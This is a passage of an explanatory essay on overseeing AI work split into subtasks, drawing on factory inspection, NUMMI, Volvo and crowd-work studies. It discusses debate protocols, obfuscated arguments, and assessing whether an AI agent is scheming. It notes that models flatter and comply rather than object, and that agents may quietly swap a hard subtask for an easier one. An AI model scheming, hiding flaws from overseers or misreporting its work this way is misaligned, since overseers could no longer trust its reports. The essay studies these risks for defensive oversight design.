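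The results don't rule out a moderate benefit, since the odds of an error with a check could have been anywhere from about a third lower to a fifth higher. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking works. Where the rules didn't require a second check, nurses asked for one on about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error on those doses were 29 per cent lower. Nurses may have asked when a dose worried them and then looked at it properly, or careful nurses may ask more often.

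*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients. A second checker can also make each nurse feel less responsible for the result. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a systematic review found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies the review compared hadn't defined or measured whether the checks were independent.

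*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* gives the usual advice that the second nurse should work from the original order and compare it with the prepared dose before seeing the first nurse's check. The equivalent for AI systems is to give the checker the question and the evidence but not the first worker's answer. MAKER does this, since no voter sees another's vote. However, hiding the answer prevents only priming. Two copies of a model can still misread the same list in the same way without seeing each other's work.

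Taylor thought inspection had to be working before anyone pushed for more output, because an increase in quantity would otherwise probably lower quality. *Shop Management* therefore makes the inspector the first of the new foremen to meet the workers. It also describes Taylor's most careful arrangement, which was for women who spent ten and a half hours a day examining steel balls for bicycles, looking for tiny dents, scratches, cracks and soft spots. Four trusted over-inspectors re-examined lots from the day before, and the foreman changed the number on each lot so that the over-inspectors didn't know whose work they were checking.

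The scheme also tested the over-inspectors. According to *Shop Management*, every two or three days the foreman prepared a lot with known numbers of perfect balls and of each kind of defective ball, and nobody could tell it from the others. Taylor claimed in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that 35 women ended up doing the work of 120, and more accurately. The pig-iron story is a reason to be wary of his figures, and he made other changes at the same time. But planting lots is still a good idea, because it measures how many faults the checkers miss.

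An overseer can also use planted errors to test whether checkers make their mistakes independently. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 of 100 planted errors. If their misses were unrelated, only about one error would get past both. If seven do, the second checker has reduced the misses only from ten to seven, and the money would probably be better spent on a different kind of checker.

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming later argued that manufacturers should stop depending on mass inspection and build quality into the process instead. Inspection removes a bad part but doesn't fix whatever produced it. A designer of AI agents might likewise respond to a bad step by adding votes, when changing how the prompt describes the position would prevent the error. Such changes are more likely when workers can stop the process after finding a fault.

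### Faults that lie between the parts

Voting on the answers would not have fixed the tram comparison, where every figure was right but the interest rate was missing, or the three mismatched costs per kilometre, each of which was correct on its own terms. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, gives a similar example from travel planning, where agents satisfy most individual constraints but often fail to produce a plan that meets them all.

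Small units improve error correction when workers give the right answer to each unit more often than any other answer, someone can recognise that answer without seeing the other units, and the next worker needs only that answer. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions, as do many lookups and calculations. When correctness depends on how two parts fit together, smaller units create more connections between parts, and a checker who sees one unit at a time can't inspect those connections. Catching a bug like the one that survived a chain of 41 programmers requires a test that runs the whole program.

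Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit in tiny steps. An agent that handles one step knows little and can affect little, so people can audit it more easily, and agents that run separately have less chance to collude. The benefit is plausible when harm is visible in a single step, but a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless, and the agents carrying them out would be no more able than the checkers to notice the harm.

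Designers can reduce this problem without giving up small tasks. Pushkin and Abbé's workers looked a few moves beyond their own, so neighbouring predictions overlapped and could be used to correct one another. Santos suggests splitting the tax task only once, between working out the facts and applying the rules. In the tram job, one checker could read all three cost figures side by side and ask what each includes.

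A designer can plant errors to test whether a workflow needs a checker for how its answers fit together. The errors must include pairs of answers that are each true but don't fit together, such as two costs given in different years' prices. If the workflow misses most of these pairs, the designer should spend less of the checking time on individual answers and more on whether they fit together.

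## Combining the checked parts into one verdict

Anyone who reads the three tram costs side by side can see that they don't match. In a larger job, the overseer may have to combine hundreds of answers, each of which has passed its own check. The verdict can still be wrong, either because at least one answer is false and nobody can find it or because all the answers depend on the same doubtful assumption.

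### Arguments about an iceberg

Researchers ran into the problem of the unfindable flaw while testing debate, another way to oversee work that is too large for one person. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend different answers to a question. Each supports its answer with a few claims, and the debate moves on to one disputed claim. The debaters argue over that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a human judge can check. The judge's decision on this last claim settles the debate. If a capable opponent has searched a debater's claims for a fault and the last claim is sound, the judge has some reason to trust the claims that the debate never reached.

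In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried this with people playing the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people who understood physics well, judged by people who didn't. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. The early debates, in free text, didn't work reliably even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

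Some wrong answers survived because a word changed meaning between steps. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. Each step is true under one of the two meanings, so a judge who sees one step at a time can approve both.

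The team's remedy was to let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which step is being challenged, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

Dishonest debaters could also make claims that were each true but misleading together. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by asking in each round which answer its claims best supported, so that the honest debater could dispute the inference. An oversight workflow can do the same by making "Do these answers together support the verdict?" a separate subtask. In the tram tree, that question would at least have given someone a reason to think about interest.

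### One false claim among a thousand

The team found no remedy for what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. Such an argument reaches a wrong conclusion through a few false claims, mixed with so many true ones that searching for the false ones at random is hopeless. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which claims are false. The honest debater can only tell the judge that each claim has a small chance of being false. That doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument.

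Formal logic provides a small example. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. To defend F, the dishonest debater claims that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the "if" claim is false, and if A is false, the claim that A is true is false. Exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody can tell which. The dishonest debater then defends each of them in the same way, using two more unsettled statements, B and C:

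| Claim | False only when |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

The right-hand column covers every possibility without overlap, so exactly one of the four claims is false. Each further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, and still only one is false. A checker who tested 100 at random would find it about one time in ten. Ought's rule of rejecting a claim when any step looks weak doesn't help, because every step looks 99.9 per cent certain. Checking every claim, much as MAKER uses a vote on every move, would find the false one, but then the debate saves no work.

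The dishonest debater picks a related claim that an honest person might make, one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim and then repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected several false claims that nobody has refuted, which make it easy to support a false conclusion.

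Barnes and Christiano found they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two that were less than half written out already had about 30 claims each, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100 and 96 per cent confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of something unfamiliar. An expert may know the answer from experience and a few powerful concepts, but an argument that a lay judge can check step by step is much longer.

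This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works, and had mostly judged the arguments by eye. Nor had anyone systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, and the case would be much weaker if an expert could find them quickly. Still, the logic example shows that the difficulty can arise in principle, and Barnes and Christiano expected it to limit iterated amplification as well. In that method, a person might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and nobody could distinguish the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without examining all of it.

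They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument if it is either small enough that a search would find even a single flaw or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws.

### Making the prover find the mistake

Later work on debate builds on the idea of robust arguments. In earlier debates, the honest debater had to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let that debater express doubt instead, and require the opponent to show that the doubt is misplaced. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate goes like this:

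1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the original question. If they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the gap. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
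5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with eight subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 7/8. In the last round Alice picks one and says that 7/8 is too low. Seven times out of eight the subclaim is true and she gains 1/8 of a point. One time out of eight it is false and she loses 7/8. On average she gains

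7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0

so hiding the flaw from everyone, including herself, earns her nothing in that round. Code review works in a similar way when a programmer submits one enormous function. The reviewer may be unable to find the bug but can still give the code a low probability of being correct, and the programmer then has to produce convincing tests.

The proof extends beyond this simple case to any strategy Alice uses. Bob always has a strategy that keeps her from gaining much by lying, and it needs only moderately more computation than hers. However, the procedure that constructs Bob's strategy uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. The proof does not show whether ordinary training would find this strategy.

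### When a true argument is too delicate

Bob's freedom to doubt creates a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose her answer depends on eight subclaims, all of them true. Bob can claim that exactly one is false without saying which. If he were right, her answer would certainly be wrong, yet he gives each subclaim a 7/8 chance of being true, which is only 1/8 too low. With a thousand subclaims, his estimate for each would be only a thousandth too low.

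Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. Suppose each subanswer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors are related,

probability that the combined answer is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

Their example is whether most studies of a drug find that it works. If eight out of twelve do, two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. To deny the majority, Bob has to pick two of the eight at random to doubt, which makes his estimate for each of them wrong by 1/4. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. With 1,200 studies in the same proportions, ρ is still 4. For a proof, ρ is the number of necessary steps, so it is 12 for a proof with twelve and 1,200 for a proof with 1,200, at which point the guarantee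 is worthless.

Stability also affects how much training the method needs. For a tree of depth d, getting a useful signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, which is about a thousand when d is 5 and ρ is 4. Picking one of twelve subclaims at random in each round would take about 250,000 debates to reach a particular flaw. But stability usually comes from having many pieces of evidence, and Bob's work grows quickly with their number. The upper bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵐ for m subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. A trained model might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

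The first version of the main theorem had an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability. The original definition used the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the new one uses each subclaim's overall probability. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, their summary of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) said that stable arguments always exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The corrected paper does not include that result.

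Alice's argument has to be stable for her to win when she is right, but Bob can beat her when she is wrong even if it is unstable. Instability therefore makes the protocol more likely to reject good work than to approve bad work. That is often the better mistake for an overseer, though a workflow that rejects most correct answers will not stay in use for long. The guarantee also concerns average rewards in training, so the wrong debater can still win a single debate, and an overseer can't treat its result as a proof.

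Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had originally asked how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and an overseer who rejects everything that might be obfuscated hasn't answered that question. In her view, the protocol does not solve the original examples. Irving agreed that the work leaves the practical question open. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among the assumptions its case depends on, and notes that the new protocol itself requires stability. Only experiments can establish how often real questions have stable arguments.

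### Ten findings and one assumption

A verdict can also be wrong even when every part is sound and nobody is hiding anything. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. Someone then combines the findings into an overall probability that the new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all share an assumption about how such agents work.

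They attach no numbers to this, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose the odds of danger start out even, and each of the ten findings halves them. If the findings are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024, and the probability of danger is about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all ten findings rest on an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, they reveal nothing, and the odds of danger are still even. Leaving that 10 per cent unchanged by the findings, the probability of danger is

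0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent, which is some fifty times higher, even if each paper is right about its own results.

| Number of findings | Danger if the findings are independent | Danger if a shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false | Danger if that chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

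Ten more findings of the same kind would hardly change the probability, because it can't fall below half the chance that the assumption is false. A study that reduced that chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would change the probability far more.

Holding the 10 per cent fixed may even understate the danger. Suppose that sound tests always give a reassuring result for a safe agent and give one half the time for a dangerous agent, while tests that rest on the false assumption always give a reassuring result. Ten reassuring results in a row are then a reason to suspect the tests. The chance that the assumption is false rises from 10 to about 18 per cent, and the probability of danger is about 9 per cent.

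The agents that produce findings can share errors, just as AI judges can. So can human reviewers with the same biases, or a whole field that uses the same methods. These links between errors become harder to find as the amount of research grows, and comparing findings two at a time may not reveal them. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and notes whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

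Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Most treat the answers as if they fitted together like the steps of a deduction. Debate researchers had dealt with a small version of the problem. In the logic example, a debater who gives the claims "A" and "if A, then F" 50 per cent each seems to allow a 25 per cent chance that both are true, when the real chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano let later answers depend on earlier ones, so the debater can say that the "if" claim has no chance of being true if A is. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can similarly describe how the subclaims in one split are related. But the debate then follows a single subclaim, so nobody maps the links between distant branches. A stable argument tolerates linked errors, but this limits its guarantee, which can't bring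 the risk down to 0.1 per cent if each finding has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

### Subtasks that still need judgement

An overseer who knew all these links would still have to decide how much each finding matters. A subtask in a safety assessment might be to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether a new agent is scheming. That task is itself fuzzy, but existing protocols generally assume that one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly. Irving, who co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, had made a related point about prover-estimator debate. If human judgements are systematically biased, the answer may be wrong even when somebody checks the entire tree, so a quicker way of checking the tree can't be relied on to correct the error.

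Bowkis and colleagues say splitting still helps as long as people can judge each subtask more accurately than the whole, and consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. But judging each part more accurately does not always make the final verdict more accurate. Suppose an overseer would judge the whole correctly 70 per cent of the time, and each of ten parts correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all ten judgements are right only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the time. Splitting would then make the verdict less accurate if one mistake were enough to make it wrong, but could make it much more accurate if it would still be right after one or two mistakes.

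### Reducing and mapping what the findings share

Bowkis and colleagues propose, as one remedy, reducing the number of findings that anyone has to combine. An agent would periodically turn a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people could examine closely. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. This would make the links easier to trace, but it would not necessarily remove a shared mistake, because studies that reproduced the mistake would score well. Having an agent pick the ten most important existing papers has a similar drawback, since the overseer must then trust the agent's choice.

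Another proposal is to use Bayesian belief networks, as in the safety assessment of engineered systems. These diagrams show which uncertain statements depend on which others, with probabilities attached. Such a diagram would connect all ten findings to one assumption, and the calculation would give 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. However, the diagram can include only the links that someone has thought of.

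Bowkis and colleagues also want researchers to test how well agents predict sets of related events, and to develop new protocols using questions that experts can answer but lay judges can't. In another exercise, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team would try to find them. To test recombination, some of the hidden errors should be false assumptions that several papers share.

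In Taylor's shop, only the planning office staff could see the whole job, and they saw the work largely through returned cards and condensed reports. An overseer who combines ten approved findings is in a similar position, and will learn of a shared assumption only if the reports have a place to record it. Each worker should therefore return the assumptions behind an answer along with the answer. The overseer can then recalculate the verdict without each assumption in turn. In the example, dropping the shared assumption raises the probability of danger from 0.1 per cent back to 50 per cent, so the overseer should investigate that assumption first.

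## Giving those who do the parts the authority and skill to question the whole

A worker who returns an answer along with its assumptions has still done the subtask as written. Sometimes it would help more if the worker replied that the subtask itself is wrong, because it rests on a false premise or leaves out something important. Taylor let workers suggest improvements, but they had to follow the instruction card until the planning room changed it. In the 1980s, managers at a car factory in California kept Taylor's practice of timing jobs with a stopwatch, but had the workers do the timing.

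### One factory under two managements

General Motors (GM) built cars at its Fremont factory from 1963 to 1982. By the end, between a fifth and a quarter of the workers were absent on a typical day, and the union had more than 700 unresolved grievances. The factory reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, a joint venture between GM and Toyota that Toyota ran. About 85 per cent of the first 2,200 production workers had worked at the old plant, and NUMMI rehired the entire union leadership. For *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, Adler (1992) interviewed NUMMI managers, union officials and workers, including some of the plant's sharpest critics.

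The jobs stayed narrow. An assembly worker repeated a cycle of about a minute, with every motion prescribed. The old plant had set jobs that kept an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds in every 60, and at NUMMI the figure was nearer 57. One manager described the method as an intelligent application of Taylor's time and motion studies. But GM had employed 82 industrial engineers at Fremont, while NUMMI had none who decided how people should work. Each team wrote its own standard in four stages:

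1. Workers learned to analyse a job, then timed one another with a stopwatch. Nobody could run between stations, because the pace had to be one they could keep up.
2. The team took the best performance, broke it into small pieces and looked for a better way of doing each piece.
3. The team leader compared the result with the best method on the other shift.
4. Both shifts adopted one written method and followed it exactly until somebody proposed a better one.

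The people who wrote the method also had to work by it, so they soon discovered whether the pieces fitted together. Taylor's procedure lacked that test. Ted Holman, a team leader, told Adler that some very silly ideas passed a team's own analysis and were found out only when people tried them. A method's success could depend on the height of a parts rack or the position of a hose, which an engineer in an upstairs office couldn't see.

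Joel Smith, a union official, described how most American car plants used to work. An engineer worked out a method on paper. The foreman agreed to it, then redesigned the job to his own liking. The worker agreed to the foreman's version but did the job a third way, pretending otherwise when the boss walked past. With several shifts, the official method described work that nobody did, so nobody could use it to trace a defect. An agent pipeline can develop the same problem if agents quietly reinterpret bad subtasks instead of returning them, because the list of subtasks the overseer reads will no longer match the work done.

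NUMMI's teams had much less freedom than the composite teams in the British mines. They had to agree on each method with the other shift and with the teams before and after them on the line, so in effect they could change the plan but not depart from it on their own.

### Stopping the line

Workers at NUMMI could also stop production. A worker who saw a fault pulled a cord, and the team leader came over. If they solved the problem before the next car was due, they pulled the cord again and the line kept moving. Otherwise it stopped. Gary Convis, who ran manufacturing, estimated that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line stood still for about 30 minutes a shift. At roughly a car a minute, that meant about 30 fewer cars a shift.

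Convis measured quality improvement by the gradual fall in pulls. But pulls also fall when workers give up reporting faults. Bob Silva, a team leader from the union's minority faction, complained that managers would rush over and restart the line, sometimes without staying to learn what was wrong, because people upstairs were counting the downtime. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem was temporary. A fall in the number of objections from AI agents would be ambiguous in the same way, but planted faults can resolve the ambiguity. If objections become rarer while the agents still report the same share of planted faults, the work has probably improved.

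The company also tried to make it safe for workers to point out waste. When sales fell in 1987, NUMMI had 264 more workers than it needed, and it assigned them to training and improvement projects instead of laying them off. Even so, Carlos Romero, an assembly worker, said he would be a fool to tell managers about spare seconds in his job, because they would give him more work to fill the time. Taylor called this kind of concealment soldiering. A copy of a model has no spare seconds to protect, but training that rewards only finished subtasks could also teach it not to object.

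### How much the new rules explain

John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI, calculated how the plant compared with its predecessor and with the Toyota plant in Japan it was modelled on.

| | GM at Fremont | NUMMI | Toyota at Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per car | 43.1 (in 1978) | 20.8 (in 1986) | 18.0 |
| Reliability score from a consumer magazine | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

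Absence fell to 3 or 4 per cent, and workers filed only about 30 grievances in the first four years. By 1991, over 90 per cent of employees said in company surveys that they were satisfied with their work. Even the critics Adler interviewed preferred NUMMI to the old plant.

Several other things changed at the same time. Toyota's cars were easy to build. Krafcik found that NUMMI took 19.9 fewer hours per car than GM's Framingham plant, but only 11.2 fewer after he corrected for differences in product and equipment, such as the size of the car, the number of welds and the amount of automation. The workers also had good reason to fear losing their jobs again, because about 40 per cent of those GM had laid off were still unemployed at the end of 1983. NUMMI had also dismissed more than 80 people for breaking its strict new rules on absence. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee,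 replied that many other plants had closed and laid people off without any such improvement, because their managers had carried on as before.

The study can't separate the effect of letting workers write the standards from the effects of better parts, better training and fear. The same work design also didn't succeed everywhere. The Swedish researcher Christian Berggren pointed out in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* that two other Japanese-run plants in North America used it with very different results. At one of them, a manager told him the workforce was very unhappy. So NUMMI is strong evidence that narrow, timed tasks don't have to produce absence and bad work, but weaker evidence about what prevents those problems.

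Workers' control over the standards also had limits. Lamar Huntzinger, another assembly worker, said the written method for his job often left out fetching parts from a bin or replacing a broken tool, so he had to rush to make up the time. Silva said managers expected older workers to match the pace of the young night shift. The labour writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter called the approach "management by stress" in a book excerpt published by Against the Current (1989). Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997), in *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System*, studied a model change at NUMMI that physically strained workers. They concluded that involving workers does not remove every conflict of interest with managers, and that it does more for safety when strong regulators and a strong employee voice support it.

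### Whole cars at Uddevalla

Volvo had taken the opposite approach at its Uddevalla plant in Sweden, which opened in 1989. Instead of an assembly line, the plant had about forty small teams working in parallel, each building complete cars. A worker's cycle of tasks lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours.

In the summer of 1991, workers at Volvo's Uddevalla plant noticed that tightening the joint between two fuel pipes bent the shorter pipe against the plastic fuel tank, where it might eventually rub a hole. Volvo's main plant, Torslanda, built the same model on an assembly line, and nobody there had noticed. At Torslanda one person fixed the short pipe to the tank, a second fixed the long pipe to the car, and a third fitted the tank and tightened the joint. At Uddevalla one person did all three jobs and saw the pipe move. A process engineer at Uddevalla proposed a rubber sleeve as a temporary remedy,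 but it took some persuasion to get the designers to come and look. They then adopted the sleeve at both plants and redesigned the joint for the next year's cars.

This is only one case, and repeating a narrow job can reveal other faults. Someone who fits the same dashboard a hundred times a day will soon complain if it needs six kinds of screw. A worker who builds whole cars and fits six dashboards a day may not mind, but is better placed to notice how many kinds of screw the entire car uses, so an overseer would want to hear from both workers.

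Adler and Robert Cole compared the two plants in *Designed for Learning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1993), after Volvo announced it would close Uddevalla. They thought Uddevalla would be the more pleasant place to work, but that NUMMI was better at learning. With a one-minute cycle and a written method, a NUMMI team could see exactly where a job went wrong and pass the correction to everyone who did it. A Uddevalla team knew only how long its whole two-hour cycle had taken, and had no good way to pass an improvement to other teams. Berggren answered that this described an early stage at Uddevalla. By his figures, assembly time there fell from 59 hours per car in late 1990 to 36 in October 1992, and in its last months the plant introduced a programme to spread the best methods between teams.

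Both sides could find support in the figures. Adler and Cole adjusted Uddevalla's 36 hours per car to about 26 to compare it with a 1989 international survey. Japanese luxury carmakers averaged 16.9 hours in that survey, which Adler and Cole reduced to about 9 by leaving out welding, painting and salaried staff, since Uddevalla's figure didn't include them. In a 1992 survey, American buyers reported 83 problems per 100 cars from NUMMI and 124 from Uddevalla. Absence at Uddevalla was about 22 per cent in 1990, including long-term disability, though Swedish sick pay was generous. Berggren objected that a Volvo was harder to build than a Toyota and that Uddevalla was using only half its capacity.

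Comparing Uddevalla with Torslanda, another Volvo plant in Sweden, is a fairer test of long cycles. Uddevalla matched Torslanda's productivity in 1991, and American buyers reported fewer problems with its cars than with Torslanda's, which had 144 per 100 cars. So whole-car work didn't do the serious harm to performance that many people expected, but there is no good evidence that Uddevalla would have caught up with NUMMI. Adler and Cole agreed that Volvo didn't close Uddevalla for poor performance. The company was selling far fewer cars than it could build, and its managers wanted to cut overheads.

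The two systems were also more alike than the argument implies. *Technology Convergence and System Divergence* (2025) compares Toyota with Uddevalla and finds that both supplied parts in kits and arranged assembly in an order that made sense to the worker. A small subtask can still show the person doing it how it fits into the whole.

### Plans that crowd workers could not change

Online crowd work resembles AI oversight more than car assembly does, because strangers receive written subtasks and return digital results. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six crowd teams building websites and web applications. Each team had a workflow that fixed the tasks and their order in advance. The researchers studied the workers' chat logs, survey answers and finished work to see what happened when the workflow no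 longer suited the job.

The workflows helped people see who was doing what, but they also often kept workers from changing the plan when they found problems with it. Such problems are common in web development, where a programmer may find that a design can't work as drawn after the designer has finished and left. Retelny and colleagues concluded that fixed workflows may be fundamentally limited for complex work, which keeps requiring changes that nobody can specify beforehand.

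Six case studies can't show how often this happens, and they had no comparison group of teams with the power to replan. They do show why a well-designed plan isn't enough. NUMMI's methods were at least as rigid day to day, but the people using them had a recognised way to change them.

### Agents that comply without asking

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), describes a similar risk in chains of AI agents. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that someone carries out without considering whether they make sense. For current AI models, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model generally complies with whatever doesn't break a firm rule.

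Suppose a councillor asks whether the city can afford a tram. Agent A asks agent B about building costs, and B asks agent C what French trams have cost to build. No request is harmful, and C's answer may be accurate, but A left out running costs at the first step. Tomašev and colleagues expect small mismatches like this to spread further as chains get longer, with each agent passing work along instead of taking responsibility for it.

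Their remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", which means that an agent should recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough in context to challenge or refer to a person. They also warn about the authority gradient, an aviation term for a difference in rank or experience large enough to hinder communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior knows and leave out part of the instruction, while the junior may hesitate to object. AI models similarly tend to flatter and follow instructions rather than object.

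This is a proposed framework, and much depends on how well agents judge when to object. Suppose a job has 1,000 subtasks, ten of them faulty. The agents object to eight of the faulty ones, but also to 5 per cent of the sound ones. That makes about 58 objections, only one in seven of them justified. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing them all takes nearly five hours. If the agents object to only 1 per cent of the sound subtasks, it takes an hour and a half. NUMMI limited disruption by sending the team leader first, who could often deal with the problem before the line stopped. In a pipeline, the agent that wrote the subtask could answer simple queries and leave only the rest for a person.

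Adding more agents to the chain may also give less protection than it seems to. If three agents each have an independent 30 per cent chance of questioning a bad instruction, there is a 34 per cent chance that none of them will. If they are copies that always notice or miss the same things, that chance rises to 70 per cent.

Permission to object is of little use to an agent that doesn't know what the work is for. Agent C can't notice that running costs are missing if it has never seen the councillor's question. This is another reason to include the line in a subtask note that states the subtask's purpose. NUMMI's workers had much more context than such a line provides. They learned several of their team's jobs, and in one department the manager gave every worker the monthly report that managers received.

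### What tests of questioning agents have found

Most of the experiments so far concern agents that ask a user for missing details. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents bug reports with important information removed. In one version, the agents could question a simulated user who had the full report. Agents that asked recovered much of what was missing and fixed significantly more bugs. But the models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so they couldn't be relied on to ask at the right times. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

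Cognition's small model had similar trouble knowing when to consult a larger one.

Neither case took agents deep in a pipeline and compared those that could refuse a subtask or revise the plan with those that had to comply. A designer can run a small version of this comparison with three pipelines. One does every subtask as written, a second may send questions back, and a third may also propose a different subtask. All three get the same number of tokens, and half of the test jobs contain a planted fault in the plan, such as a false premise or a missing question. The designer then counts the faults that each pipeline catches and the sound subtasks that it disrupts. These faults deserve at least as much attention as wrong answers, because most pipeline failures in one well-known classification began with instructions or with what passed between agents.

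The third pipeline has its own risk, because an agent that can rewrite its subtask may replace a hard question with an easier one, or an awkward question with a harmless one. NUMMI's rule that nobody could change a method alone is a sensible precaution. An agent could return a short form stating which words it can't act on, what evidence shows the problem and what it would do instead, and then wait for approval. A fixed form also leaves less room for the persuasive messages that Wentworth feared would move up a tree.

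### Varied work for people who check

The right to question a plan is more useful to someone who can tell when the plan is wrong. A job made up entirely of small checks may not teach that skill.

Staats and Gino (2012), in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, studied two and a half years of records from a Japanese bank's line for processing home-loan applications, where each worker did one step at a time. People worked faster within a single day if they kept to the same task, but over many days those with more varied experience became more productive. Madiedo (2020), in *Capturing the Benefits of Worker Specialization*, summarises the study as finding that the costs of specialisation could outweigh its benefits among workers who had little experience of other tasks.

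The records measure speed, not whether someone notices that a loan makes no sense. But they suggest a reasonable schedule for human checkers, who could do one kind of check all day and switch to another the next. This schedule would make little difference for a copy of a model that starts each subtask with no memory of earlier ones.

### Overseers who no longer do the work

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the larger difficulty of supervising automated industrial processes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave an operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Failures are usually harder to handle than normal running, so the operator needs more skill than before but gets almost no practice. Watching is also hard to sustain, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for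 much more than half an hour.

Bainbridge saw that the problem might take a generation to appear. The first people to monitor an automated plant could rely on what they had learned from running it by hand, but their successors wouldn't have that knowledge. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the largest investment in training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to step in. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator.

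The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that after doctors began using AI that points out possible growths, the share of patients in whom they found one without its help fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

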